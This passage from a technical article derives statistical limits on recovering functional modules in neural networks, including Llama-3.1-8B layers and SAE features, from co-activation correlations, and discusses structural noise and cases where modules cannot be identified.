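These theorems assume that links are independent once the labels are fixed, but the entries of a co-activation matrix cannot be. If units 1 and 3 each have a correlation of 0.9 with unit 2, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62. The entries also vary in strength, whereas links in the model are either present or absent.

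The thresholds above are for a model that puts each node in exactly one group, though Moore mentions versions with overlapping groups. A neuron that takes part in several computations has no single correct label in this model. The groups also have equal expected sizes and the same link probabilities, and other arrangements have different thresholds. Kawamoto and Kabashima (2016), in *Detectability thresholds of general modular graphs*, studied patterns in which each group links densely to several groups. They found by a non-rigorous calculation that some of these patterns are undetectable at low mean degree even with almost no noise. In a simulation with 30,000 nodes and a mean degree of 4, belief propagation recovered nothing from one such pattern even when nearly every link followed it.

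A sharp threshold exists only in the limit of infinite size. In a finite graph, accuracy rises gradually around the critical point. Reichardt and Leone compared their theory for infinite graphs with published results on 128-node graphs and found good agreement except near the transition, where they attributed the differences to the graphs' small size.

Finally, the analyst sees one graph, once. Its mean degree limits the evidence about each node, and nothing the analyst does can raise it.

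## How does the limit change when the data are correlations measured over many inputs?

When the data are correlations, the limit falls as researchers record activations on more inputs. If $N$ units form $K$ modules, with correlation $\rho$ between units in the same module and none between units in different modules, spectral clustering on $T$ inputs starts to find the modules when $\rho$ exceeds about $K/\sqrt{NT}$. Using four times as many inputs therefore halves the correlation needed.

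Community detection in random graphs would improve in the same way if several independent graphs shared the same hidden groups. *Community detection in sparse time-evolving graphs with a dynamical Bethe-Hessian* (2020) includes this case, in which averaging $T$ graphs lowers the threshold by a factor of $\sqrt{T}$. Each input to a trained network is like another graph, because the modules stay the same while the activity changes.

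### A factor model of modules

The simplest model gives each module $k$ a signal $z_k(t)$ that all its members share on input $t$, and gives each unit $i$ a private noise term $\varepsilon_i(t)$:

$$x_i(t) = \sqrt{\rho}\, z_{k(i)}(t) + \sqrt{1-\rho}\; \varepsilon_i(t),$$

where $k(i)$ is the module of unit $i$. All the signals and noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Every unit then has variance 1, two units in the same module have correlation $\rho$, and two units in different modules have correlation 0. Neuman, Smiljanić and Rosvall (2025), in *Reliable data clustering with Bayesian community detection*, use the same correlation structure for their simulations.

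With unlimited inputs, the correlation matrix would be

$$R = (1-\rho)\, I + m\rho \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{u}_k \mathbf{u}_k^\top,$$

where $m = N/K$ is the number of units in a module and $\mathbf{u}_k$ has entries $1/\sqrt{m}$ for the members of module $k$ and 0 elsewhere. This matrix has $K$ eigenvalues equal to $1 - \rho + m\rho$, one per module, and all the others equal $1-\rho$. A weak correlation can therefore produce a large eigenvalue if the module is big. For a module of 143 units with $\rho = 0.02$, the eigenvalue is 3.8.

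### The band of noise eigenvalues

With a finite number of inputs $T$, the measured correlation between two unrelated units scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{T}$. Each error is small, but each row of the matrix has $N$ of them, and together they spread out the eigenvalues. For $N$ unrelated units, the eigenvalues fill a band from $(1-\sqrt{N/T})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{N/T})^2$, with a density called the Marchenko-Pastur distribution. If $T$ is smaller than $N$, some eigenvalues are also exactly zero. With 14,336 unrelated units and 10,000 inputs, the largest eigenvalue would be about 4.8, even though every eigenvalue of the true correlation matrix is 1.

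People who cluster stock prices use this band as a filter. *Signature-Based Community Detection for Time Series* (2023) attributes all eigenvalues below the band's upper edge to noise. It also removes the largest eigenvalue, which reflects the movement of the whole market, and looks for groups in what remains. A signal that drives all the units of a neural network at once would produce a similar eigenvalue.

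A real module can fail to produce an eigenvalue outside the band. According to *Limits of spiked random matrices I* (2010), the top eigenvalue behaves exactly as it would with no signal when the signal strength is below a critical value. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché discovered this transition, now called the BBP transition, for complex Gaussian data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. In *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, Baik and Silverstein extended the analysis to real-valued data and to non-Gaussian data, such as most neural activations.

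### Deriving the threshold

The derivation closely follows the one for graphs. Dividing all variances by $1-\rho$ gives the private noise a variance of 1 and gives each module a strength of

$$\theta = \frac{m\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

Let $M$ be the sample correlation matrix of $N$ unrelated units, and let $q = N/T$. With one module present, the sample matrix has the same eigenvalues as $M(I + \theta\, \mathbf{u}\mathbf{u}^\top)$. If $v$ is an eigenvector of this product with eigenvalue $z$, then $(zI - M)v = \theta\, M\mathbf{u}\,(\mathbf{u}^\top v)$. Multiplying by $\mathbf{u}^\top (zI-M)^{-1}$ and cancelling $\mathbf{u}^\top v$ gives

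$$\frac{1}{\theta} = \mathbf{u}^\top (zI-M)^{-1} M \mathbf{u}.$$

The noise has no relation to the module, so the right-hand side is close to its average over all directions. For the Marchenko-Pastur distribution, that average is

$$\frac{s - \sqrt{s^2 - 4q}}{2q}, \qquad s = z - 1 - q.$$

This is the function that appeared in the graph derivation, with $q = N/T$ in place of the mean degree $c$. In a graph, the chance deviations in one row of the matrix have a total variance of $c$. In a correlation matrix, the total is $N$ entries times $1/T$. The solution is $s = \theta + q/\theta$, and it lies outside the band only if $\theta > \sqrt{q}$, which means

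$$\frac{m\rho}{1-\rho} > \sqrt{\frac{N}{T}}.$$

The vectors $\mathbf{u}_k$ of different modules are perpendicular, and each module must meet this condition separately. For equal modules and small $\rho$, the condition becomes $\rho > K/\sqrt{NT}$.

Shilov and colleagues searched 30 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, each with 14,336 neurons. If one layer consisted of 100 equal modules, the limits would be as follows.

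| Independent inputs | Scatter of a single correlation | Top of the noise band | Smallest detectable $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 4.83 | 0.0083 |
| 100,000 | 0.0032 | 1.90 | 0.0026 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0010 | 1.25 | 0.00083 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00032 | 1.08 | 0.00026 |

In every row, the smallest detectable correlation is about 0.84 times the scatter of a single measured correlation, so the measured correlation between two neurons is not enough to tell whether they belong to the same module. The eigenvector can identify the module's neurons because it combines evidence from all 143 of them.

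### A limit that recedes

In this model, any correlation above zero becomes detectable with enough inputs, about $K^2/(N\rho^2)$. For the layer above, that is 700,000 inputs when $\rho = 0.001$ and 70 million when $\rho = 0.0001$. The detectability threshold therefore falls as the number of inputs grows, whereas for a single graph it is fixed. These results account only for sampling noise, since irregularities in the true correlations do not shrink as $T$ grows.

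Simulations show the same dependence on $T$. In *Community detection in networks without observing edges*, Hoffmann, Peel and colleagues (2018) generated 100 time series in five groups and varied the number of observations. They fitted a factor model directly to the series, without building a correlation matrix. Recovery improved with more observations and with greater separation between the groups, and even short series were enough when the groups were well separated.

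The BBP condition allows fewer inputs than units ($T < N$), although some filtering methods call for more inputs than units. *Community detection for correlation matrices* (2013) follows the convention that $T$ should exceed $N$ and tests its method on 1,000 series with 50,000 time points each, in eight groups of 35 to 215 series. Larger groups can meet the BBP condition with weaker correlations. With that many series and time points, the smallest group would need a correlation of 0.004 to produce an eigenvalue outside the band, and the largest would need 0.0007.

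Many researchers keep only the correlations above a cut-off and treat them as unweighted links. This discards information, but may raise the smallest detectable $\rho$ only modestly. For the layer with 100 modules, the estimated increase is about 15% with a cut-off at two standard errors and about two-thirds with a cut-off at zero. This estimate applies the same spectral condition to the resulting graph and treats its links as independent. Neuman and colleagues used a clustering method that selects the cut-off giving the most compact description of the graph. With 100 inputs and four clusters of 64 units, the selected cut-off was 0.22, or about 2.2 standard errors.

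Neuman and colleagues conclude that the number of units matters only weakly. Their theoretical measure is the overlap between the distributions of single correlations inside and between clusters, which leaves out the gain from pooling over more members. That is why their conclusion seems to conflict with the $\sqrt{N}$ in the formula, which implies that doubling the units in every module should lower the spectral limit by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

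### Features that rarely fire

Each SAE feature is active on few tokens, so two features rarely fire together even if they belong to the same module. Suppose a dictionary has 65,536 features divided into 100 equal modules, and each feature fires on 1 token in 10,000. On average, between six and seven features are active on a token.

Let $p$ be the firing rate, and suppose that two features in the same module fire together $r$ times as often as chance would have it. They are then both active on a fraction $rp^2$ of tokens, and their phi coefficient is

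$$\rho = \frac{rp^2 - p^2}{p(1-p)} \approx (r-1)\,p.$$

Putting this into the BBP condition gives

$$r > 1 + \frac{K}{p\sqrt{NT}}.$$

A module can be recovered from a million tokens only if its members fire together about 4.9 times as often as they would by chance. With 100 million tokens, 1.4 times is enough.

The Kesten-Stigum condition gives nearly the same answer when each coincidence between two features is treated as a link. In a million tokens, a pair coincides $Tp^2 = 0.01$ times on average by chance, so a feature has about 655 links, of which 6.6 would fall inside its own module by chance. The condition requires the feature to have more than $\sqrt{655} \approx 26$ extra links inside its module, for a total of about 32, or 4.9 times the number expected by chance. Counting the extra links that the modules add raises the factor to 5.0. At this threshold, a pair in the same module coincides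 only 0.05 times on average, so about 95% of such pairs never fire together in the data set.

The two formulas differ more for rarer features. If every feature fired on 1 token in 100,000, a million tokens would require a factor of 40 under the BBP formula and 48 under Kesten-Stigum. With more tokens, many pairs fire together more than once, so each link has a count. In *Detectability threshold in weighted modular networks*, Radicchi, Silva and colleagues (2025) derive thresholds for such graphs with two equal groups, assuming Poisson counts. When the average count is far below one and any pair can have a link, their condition reduces to the Kesten-Stigum condition.

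Pair counts are not independent, although the graph calculation assumes they are. A token that activates three features adds a link between each pair of them, which makes a triangle. In the example with a million tokens, a random graph with 655 independent links per node would have about 47 million triangles. The tokens that activate three or more features would add roughly 47 million more, even with no modules. An analyst who compared the triangle count with that of a random graph would wrongly conclude that there were modules. Radicchi and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem when they apply their theory to correlation matrices, whose entries all come from the same underlying data.

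The BBP calculation avoids this error because it starts from the activations. It is still approximate here, since the theory works best when many units are active on each input. The agreement between the two conditions supports the rough size of the required factor, but not its value to two digits.

### Guarantees for block covariance models

Real modules, such as those for French and for law, can be correlated with each other. Bunea, Giraud and colleagues (2015), in *Model assisted variable clustering*, study a more general family, the G-block covariance models, in which the covariance between two different units depends only on which modules they belong to:

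$$\Sigma = A C A^\top + \Gamma.$$

Here $A$ records the module of each unit, $C$ holds the covariances within and between modules, and $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix of private noise. A shared signal per module, as in the factor model, is one way to produce this structure. In that case, the distance between the two most similar modules is

$$\Delta(C) = \min_{j<k} \left( C_{jj} + C_{kk} - 2C_{jk} \right),$$

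the mean squared difference between their signals. In the factor model above it equals $2\rho$. If it is positive and every module has at least two members, the covariance matrix determines the modules uniquely. So a researcher with unlimited inputs could recover every one of them.

With finite data, Bunea and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee exact recovery when $\Delta(C)$ is below a constant times

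$$\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{mT}} + \frac{\log N}{T}.$$

A fast algorithm comes close. Bunea, Giraud and colleagues (2016), in *PECOK*, replace the search over all partitions by a convex optimisation problem and prove that the solution recovers every module when $\Delta(C)$ exceeds a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\max(K, \log N)}{mT}} + \frac{\max(K, \log N)}{T}.$$

These formulas take the noise variance to be about 1. For more than $\log N$ modules and more inputs than units, the PECOK condition is that the signal exceeds a constant times $K/\sqrt{NT}$. This is the same scaling as the BBP limit for doing better than chance. Exact recovery is impossible in a sparse graph, but in a correlation matrix every unit has a measured correlation with every other, and a fast method can place all units correctly at a signal at most a constant factor above the BBP limit. The theorem does not include a value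 for the constant, so it cannot be used to calculate a numerical threshold for a particular network.

PECOK also corrects an error in k-means that persists even with infinitely many inputs. K-means minimises the total squared distance of units from their group centres. If one module is much noisier than the others, splitting it in two and merging two similar, less noisy modules can lower this total, so the best k-means division is wrong. Bunea and colleagues show that this can happen when $\Delta(C)$ is below $2/m$ times the difference between the largest and smallest noise variances. For modules of 143 units and variances that differ by 0.5, that threshold is 0.007. PECOK avoids the error by estimating the noise variances and subtracting them from the diagonal before clustering. Scaling every unit to variance 1, as correlations do, also removes most of the difference in noise variance when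 the correlations inside modules are weak.

COD, another algorithm from Bunea and colleagues, has a better guarantee for small modules. It considers two units similar if they have nearly the same covariance with each of the other units. Whatever the size of the modules, any two units in different modules must differ by more than about $\sqrt{\log N/T}$ in their covariance with at least one other unit.

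### Binary activity

The Ising block model describes units that are simply on or off. It codes the two states as $x_i = \pm 1$ and gives each pattern of activity the probability

$$P(x) \propto \exp\left( \frac{\beta_{in}}{2N} \sum_{\text{same module}} x_i x_j + \frac{\beta_{out}}{2N} \sum_{\text{different modules}} x_i x_j \right),$$

with $\beta_{in} > \beta_{out}$, so that units in the same module tend to agree. The model comes from work on social interactions, where the units might be senators and the inputs bills on which they vote.

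The model's covariance matrix has the G-block form. For modules of equal size, two units have covariance $\omega_{in}$ if they share a module and $\omega_{out}$ if they do not, and the distance $\Delta(C)$ is $2(\omega_{in} - \omega_{out})$. Bunea and colleagues say their guarantees extend earlier results for this model to any number of groups and to groups of unequal size.

The model suits neurons that are on for about half the inputs, because flipping every sign leaves the probability unchanged. A feature that fires on 1 token in 10,000 breaks that symmetry, so the rare-event calculation is a better guide for such features.

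### What a slower method could find

The BBP condition limits spectral methods. To find out whether other methods could do better, theorists treat each unit as a point with one coordinate per input. The members of a module then form a cloud around a common centre, and finding modules means clustering a mixture of Gaussians. The squared distance between two centres, divided by twice the noise variance, is about $T\rho/(1-\rho)$.

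*Computation-information gap in high-dimensional clustering* (Even, Giraud and Verzelen, 2024) covers clustering with at least as many coordinates as points, which here means at least as many inputs as units. Its results translate into three ranges for small $\rho$, apart from constants and logarithmic factors at the upper boundary.

| Correlation inside modules | Status |
|---|---|
| Below $\sqrt{K \log K/(NT)}$ | Impossible by any method |
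| Between that and the smaller of $K/\sqrt{NT}$ and $1/\sqrt{T}$ | Possible by exact k-means, which is infeasible; low-degree polynomials fail |
| Above the smaller of $K/\sqrt{NT}$ and $1/\sqrt{T}$ | Fast methods work |

*Computational lower bounds in latent models* (Even, Giraud and Verzelen, 2025) removed the unnecessary logarithmic factors from the lower bound at the BBP threshold and extended the bound to most cases with fewer inputs than units. So correlation data have an information-computation gap, as graphs do. For 100 modules, the ratio between $K/\sqrt{NT}$ and the information limit is about 4.7, ignoring constants. A conjecture from statistical physics multiplies the information limit by 2, which reduces the ratio to about 2.3. In a layer of 14,336 neurons with 10,000 inputs, the hard range would then run from a correlation of about 0.0036 to 0.0083.

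This gap matters less to researchers than the one for graphs, because adding inputs lowers both ends of it. A module in the hard range at 10,000 inputs is in the easy range at 100,000. The ratio of 2.3 in correlation corresponds to about 5.4 times as many inputs, which may well be easier to supply than a better algorithm.

Above about $\sqrt{N}$ modules, the threshold stops rising with $K$ and stays near $1/\sqrt{T}$. Each module is then small, and looking for large correlations between individual pairs works better than computing eigenvectors. With 10,000 inputs, a module of ten neurons in the same layer needs a correlation of 0.11 to produce an eigenvalue outside the noise band. But the largest correlation that chance would produce among the layer's roughly 100 million pairs is about 0.06, so the module's pairwise correlations would stand out well below 0.11. Searching only the leading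 eigenvectors could therefore miss small modules that are visible in the correlation matrix.

Two papers from late 2026 cover the opposite extreme, with more modules than inputs. Carpentier and Verzelen (2026), in *Low-degree polynomials lower bounds for clustering in small dimension*, construct on/off data in which the average product of any two inputs, taken over the units, carries no information about the modules. The same holds for products of more inputs, up to a chosen order. Spectral methods that rely on pairwise products therefore cannot detect the modules. When the modules are only slightly separated, low-degree polynomials need at least about $K^2 T^{3/2}$ units. Each unit in this construction is active on roughly half the inputs, so the construction does not describe rare features.

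Carpentier and Verzelen (2026), in *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures*, show that clustering is also hard when the centres are placed randomly. With 100 inputs and about 316 modules, recovering slightly separated modules would require on the order of 100 million units. They also report that the standard form of the conjecture linking low-degree polynomials to all fast algorithms has been disproved, but they still regard the failure of these polynomials as among the best available evidence that a problem is hard.

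Anyone who can run the network on more inputs can avoid this regime, since a few thousand inputs already outnumber a few hundred modules. For on/off data with activity near one half, the standard guarantees for spectral and distance-based methods are the same as for Gaussian data, so the three ranges in the table are still a reasonable guide to what fast methods can achieve.

### Tokens that are not independent

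All these formulas count independent inputs, but neighbouring tokens in a text are related. A neuron that responds to French tends to stay active for a whole page of French. Ten million tokens can therefore contain much less evidence than ten million independent inputs.

A measured correlation is an average of products $x_i(t)\,x_j(t)$. Let $a_i(s)$ be the correlation between unit $i$'s activity at one token and its activity $s$ tokens later. If units $i$ and $j$ are unrelated, two of these products that lie $s$ tokens apart have correlation $a_i(s)\,a_j(s)$. Adding up all the pairs of products shows that the average is as noisy as one over

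$$T_{\text{eff}} = \frac{T}{1 + 2\sum_{s \ge 1} a_i(s)\, a_j(s)}$$

independent inputs. If both units have $a(s) = 0.9^s$, the denominator is about 9.5, and ten million tokens are worth about one million. In the layer with 100 modules, the smallest detectable correlation rises from 0.00026 to about 0.0008.

The loss is larger for units that respond to the topic of a document. If two units keep the same value throughout each block of 256 tokens, ten million tokens amount to only 39,000 independent inputs, and the limit rises to 0.004. This happens only if both units vary slowly. If one of them responds to single tokens and its activity at one token is uncorrelated with its activity at the next, the sum is zero and there is no loss. The effective number of inputs therefore differs from pair to pair, and chance correlations between two slow units are more widely spread than those between other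 pairs.

Dependence between tokens leaves the modules themselves unchanged. In *Correlation networks, dynamic factor models and community detection*, Bhamidi, Patel and colleagues (2023) allow the shared signals to depend on their own past. The average correlation matrix keeps its block structure, and only the error in measuring it grows. For the same number of tokens, sampling many short passages from different documents reduces that error more than sampling a few long ones.

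## What stays hidden however many inputs are recorded?

Recording more inputs removes sampling noise, but it does not remove structural noise or make the modules identifiable. Structural noise is irregularity in the network's true correlations. For example, two units in different modules may have a true correlation of 0.02, and no amount of data will bring it to zero. This noise limits how weak a correlation clustering can detect. Modules are not identifiable when two different sets of them are compatible with exactly the same data, so the data cannot determine which set is correct even when there is no noise.

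### Irregular wiring

The factor model in the last section has no structural noise, because it gives units in different modules a true correlation of exactly zero. In a real network, correlations partly reflect connections, which are uneven. Martin, Agterberg and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral clustering of network time series via the sample covariance matrix*, analyse a model with uneven connections. A stochastic block model generates one graph with adjacency matrix $A$, and the activity of the $N$ units then follows

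$$x_t = \Phi x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\Phi$ is $A$ rescaled to keep the activity stable, and $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh noise with the same variance $\sigma^2$ at every unit. A researcher records $T$ steps of activity but never sees the graph.

With unlimited recording, the covariance matrix would be

$$\Gamma = \sigma^2 (I + \Phi^2 + \Phi^4 + \dots) = \sigma^2 (I - \Phi^2)^{-1},$$

which has the same eigenvectors as $A$. But the eigenvectors that give the groups exactly are those of the average matrix $\langle A \rangle$. Errors therefore arise in two places: the measured covariance differs from $\Gamma$, and $A$ differs from $\langle A \rangle$. For a fixed number of groups, with fixed contrast and coupling strength, the bound that Martin and colleagues prove on the total error in the eigenvectors is a constant times

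$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{c}} + \sqrt{\frac{N \log(N+T)}{T}},$$

where $c$ is the mean degree. The part that contains $T$ falls to zero as recording continues. The $1/\sqrt{c}$ part does not, and it is the usual error from clustering a single graph.

When the modules are groups in a sparse random graph, a short argument can prove that the error is real, which an upper bound cannot. The groups affect the activity only through the graph, so the recordings cannot contain more information about the groups than the graph does. For two equal groups below the Kesten-Stigum detectability threshold, no method recovers the groups from the graph better than chance, so no method can do so from the activity, however long the recording.

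In denser graphs, where the mean degree grows at least as fast as $\log N$, spectral clustering assigns every unit to the correct module with high probability if $T$ exceeds a constant times $N^2 \log^2 N$. For 14,336 units, $N^2 \log^2 N$ is about 19 billion, though simulations in the same paper suggest that a smaller $T$ is enough.

Schaub, Segarra and Tsitsiklis (2019), in *Blind identification of stochastic block models from dynamical observations*, found a similar split for a different process. Random starting values spread through a fixed hidden graph for $\tau$ steps, and the researcher records one snapshot per run. Their bound on the covariance error includes a "baseline" proportional to $\tau\sqrt{\log N/\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the smallest expected degree, and this baseline does not shrink with more runs. Waiting longer before each snapshot raises the baseline but lowers the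 sampling error, so an intermediate time gives the best bound. The bound is loose. For 14,336 units with at least 4,000 links each, the baseline after one step is about 0.65, in a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is 1, though the actual error could be far smaller.

The baseline exists because every run uses the same graph. Schaub, Segarra and Wai (2019), in *Spectral Partitioning of Time-Varying Networks with Unobserved Edges*, instead drew a new graph from the same block model for every sample. The irregularities then average out, and even a tiny difference in link probabilities allows perfect recovery with enough samples. In their simulations with 100 nodes in two groups, the error fell towards zero at every contrast they tried. A trained network uses the same weights for every input, so recording more inputs only adds activity from the same wiring.

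Structural noise can still be small. *First and second order firing statistics of large neuronal networks* (Coelho, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) studies neurons that fire with a probability equal to a base rate plus a weighted sum of the spikes one step earlier. A block model determines which neurons connect, and the weights are of order $1/N$ with random signs. The paper derives the true covariances, which unlimited recording would reveal. Two neurons in communities $a$ and $b$ have covariance $\Psi_{ab}/N$, where $\Psi_{ab}$ depends only on the communities, plus a deviation of order $\sqrt{\log N/N^3}$ at most. Relative to the signal, the deviation is therefore at most of order $\sqrt{\log N/N}$, or 0.026 for 14,336 neurons if we ignore constants. The deviation is small because each neuron connects to a fixed fraction of all the others, so irregularities in its connections average out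 over thousands of links.

That result depends on one sign of link being more common than the other. Every $\Psi_{ab}$ contains the factor $(2\beta - 1)^2$, where $\beta$ is the fraction of links that are excitatory, so the block pattern disappears when excitatory and inhibitory links are equally common. Coelho and colleagues exclude that case. A trained network has both positive and negative weights, so groups that differ only in how densely they connect could produce a much weaker pattern in its correlations.

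### A floor set by the dimension of the input

An illustrative calculation suggests how high the floor could be in one layer of a language model. Suppose $N$ linear units receive an input $z$ with $d$ uncorrelated directions of equal variance, so that unit $i$ has activation $x_i = \sum_j w_{ij} z_j$. The true covariance of units $i$ and $l$ is then

$$\Gamma_{il} = \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_{ij} w_{lj}, \qquad \text{while a sample covariance is} \qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_i(t)\, x_l(t).$$

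Apart from scaling, these sums have the same form, with $d$ weights in place of $T$ activations. Now let the weights be random, except that units in the same module have weight vectors with correlation $\rho$. This is the factor model again, with input directions in the role of inputs. The BBP condition, under which a module's eigenvalue leaves the noise band, therefore applies with $T = d$:

$$\frac{m\rho}{1-\rho} > \sqrt{\frac{N}{d}}.$$

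The noise arises because random vectors in $d$ dimensions are never exactly perpendicular. The true correlations between unrelated units scatter around zero by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.016 for $d = 4{,}096$ and 0.1 for $d = 100$.

Sampling noise comes on top of this. In the last section, a module of strength $\theta = m\rho/(1-\rho)$ produced the eigenvalue $1 + q + \theta + q/\theta$, which is the same as $\theta(1 + 1/\theta)(1 + q/\theta)$. With both kinds of noise, a standard result for products of random matrices adds one more factor:

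$$z(\theta) = \theta \left(1 + \frac{1}{\theta}\right)\left(1 + \frac{N}{d\,\theta}\right)\left(1 + \frac{N}{T\,\theta}\right).$$

The eigenvalue leaves the band once $\theta$ passes the point where $z(\theta)$ is smallest. The next table gives the smallest detectable $\rho$ for a layer of 14,336 units divided into 100 equal modules.

| Independent inputs | No structural noise | $d = 4{,}096$ | $d = 100$ |
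|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0083 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 0.0026 | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00083 | 0.013 | 0.078 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00026 | 0.013 | 0.077 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.013 | 0.077 |

The effective dimension, $d = (\sum_j v_j)^2 / \sum_j v_j^2$, where $v_j$ is the variance along direction $j$, is the number of equally strong directions that would give the same scatter. Llama-3.1-8B passes a vector of 4,096 numbers from layer to layer, so $d$ cannot exceed 4,096 for the neurons in one of its layers, and it could be much lower if most of the variance lies in a few directions.

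The information-computation gap also matters more here than with sampling noise alone, because recording more inputs does not raise $d$, which depends on the network and its data. If the formulas for correlation data hold with $d$ in place of $T$, the hard range for $d = 4{,}096$ covers correlations from about 0.006 to 0.013, however many inputs are recorded.

The weakest assumption is that the weights are random apart from the modules. Training could make the weight vectors of different modules closer to perpendicular than they would be by chance, which would lower the floor. It could also align them where that helps the network, in which case some of the apparent noise would reflect real relationships between modules.

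### What nonlinearity changes

Neurons in real networks apply a nonlinear function to their weighted sums. Suppose the sums are Gaussian with mean zero, and two of them have correlation $r$. After a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, the correlation is about $0.73r + 0.23r^2$ when $r$ is small. Correlations inside modules and chance correlations between them shrink by nearly the same factor, so the lower bound on $\rho$ hardly changes. The activations are no longer confined to $d$ dimensions, but nearly all the added variance is specific to individual neurons and reveals nothing about modules.

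Statistics more elaborate than pairwise correlations would not help under these assumptions, because the correlations between Gaussian sums determine their entire joint distribution. But real inputs are not Gaussian. If each input contains a few strong concepts, patterns across three or more units might separate modules that pairwise correlations cannot.

Nonlinearity matters more in practice for units that rarely fire. If units switch on only when their sums pass a level that 1 input in 10,000 reaches, small correlations between them shrink by a factor of about 640, but sampling noise does not shrink. With $d = 4{,}096$, sampling noise would remain the larger problem up to about 1.7 billion independent tokens. More data can therefore help a researcher who clusters rare features long after it has stopped helping one who clusters ReLU neurons.

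### Identical activations, different modules

Even unlimited data can leave some questions about a system open. In the fixed-graph model of Schaub and colleagues, the groups can be identified from the average normalised matrix, but the two link probabilities cannot, because doubling both leaves the matrix unchanged.

Functional modules can be unidentifiable in the same sense. For example, two networks can have the same weights into a hidden layer of four units, $h_1$ to $h_4$, but different weights out of it.

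| | First output | Second output | Functional modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | $h_1 + h_2$ | $h_3 + h_4$ | {1, 2} and {3, 4} |
| Network B | $h_1 + h_3$ | $h_2 + h_4$ | {1, 3} and {2, 4} |

The four hidden units have the same activations in network A as in network B on every input, so every count, correlation and higher-order statistic of those activations is also the same. An algorithm that receives only the hidden activations must return the same grouping for both networks, so it is wrong about at least one of them. If it groups the units of network A perfectly, its ARI on network B is −0.5. In larger networks built on the same pattern, that score approaches 0, the level expected by chance.

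The proof assumes that the researcher records only the hidden layer. Recording the outputs as well usually distinguishes the two networks, because the first output depends on $h_1 + h_2$ in one and $h_1 + h_3$ in the other. But if units 2 and 3 have equal activations on every recorded input, the networks also produce identical outputs. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to find inputs on which the two units differ, inspect the weights or change a unit's activation. Similarity measures based on gradients would also distinguish the networks, because the gradients depend on the outgoing weights.

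### Modules that pairwise co-activation misses

Two modules can look like one when their inputs are correlated. For example, a module for French and a module for law would look like one if all the recorded inputs were pages of French law. Suppose each module receives its own signal, and the two signals have correlation $r$ in the data. If units in the same module have correlation $\rho$, units in different modules have correlation $r\rho$. Separating the modules then takes about $1/(1-r)^2$ times as many inputs as it would with uncorrelated signals. That is 100 times as many when $r = 0.9$, and when $r = 1$ the modules can't be separated with any number of inputs.

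Even when $r$ is below 1, a researcher cannot tell from the correlation matrix whether there are two modules with correlated inputs or one module with two loosely related halves, because both produce the same matrix. Different inputs can help. For example, French recipes and English contracts would separate the units that handle French from those that handle law, but the researcher would have to suspect the confusion already to choose them.

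This problem can affect SAEs even before clustering. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two true features always occur together in the data, training an SAE to reconstruct activations cannot reliably separate them without extra assumptions. The SAE's dictionary may then contain a single feature where the network uses two.

Units can also work closely together without any pairwise correlation. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent units that are each on for half the inputs, and let $c$ be on when exactly one of them is on (the XOR function). The four equally likely patterns of $(a, b, c)$ are 000, 011, 101 and 110. Any two positions take the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 once each, so the phi coefficient of every pair is zero. The co-activation matrix is the same as for three unrelated units, even though any two units determine the third.

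An XOR relation among three neurons can be detected in their activations only by examining all three together. About 50 inputs would be enough to pick out a perfect XOR triple in a layer of 14,336 neurons, but the layer has around 490 billion triples to check. Finding a parity of four or five units would require searching far more combinations.

The exact cancellation is probably uncommon in practice. A ReLU network usually computes XOR through intermediate units, such as one for "$a$ and $b$" and one for "$a$ or $b$". Each of these has a correlation of 0.58, positive or negative, with all three members of the triple, so recording them would link the three through their correlations. The cancellation also depends on $a$ and $b$ being on half the time. If each fires on 1% of inputs, XOR is almost the same as OR, and $c$ has a correlation of 0.70 with both $a$ and $b$.

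Correlations are poor at revealing alternatives within a module when those alternatives are rare. A module that chooses between "is" and "are" might have one unit for singular subjects and another for plural ones, which never fire together. If each fires on a fraction $p$ of inputs, their phi coefficient is $-p/(1-p)$. That is −1 when $p$ is a half, but only about −0.0001 when $p$ is 1 in 10,000. Unrelated features that rare would also almost never fire together in a million tokens, so a count of zero is very weak evidence that two features are alternatives.

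Recording more tokens would eventually show that the two units never fire together, but not why. A feature for French verbs and a feature for Python loops may also never fire together, and they serve no common function. If the module contains a third unit that fires with either one, perhaps a unit that marks where a verb is expected, it could link the two.

A unit can matter a great deal even if its activation hardly varies across inputs. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave the language model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities and selected twelve neurons for each. Setting those neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their activations with values from other questions had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly constant across questions. Correlation measures only how units vary, so on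 these questions it would miss the neurons' constant contribution to the answer.

### Features of the activations or of the model

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, have argued that this problem is general. They say that methods that examine a layer's activations in isolation tend to find features of the activations, which are patterns that describe the data well. These patterns may not be features of the model, which are the quantities that its later computations use.

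A simple example is a network with two input numbers that always fall on a complicated curve. The network treats the numbers as unrelated, but its activations still trace the curve, so an analyst might mistake the curve for something the network learned.

In another example, the activations represent blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four features will learn one for each kind of object, because then only one feature is active at a time instead of two. Clustering those features could not produce a module for colour, because no feature stands for "blue".

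In a third example, ten neurons together approximate $x^2$. The next layer uses only one weighted sum of their outputs, and the other nine directions in their activity are by-products. The activations do not show which direction the next layer uses.

Critics of the argument replied that researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by changing the feature and watching the output. The Apollo researchers doubted this was enough, because it is hard to know how the output should ideally change, and changing a direction that is only close to a true feature would also affect the output.

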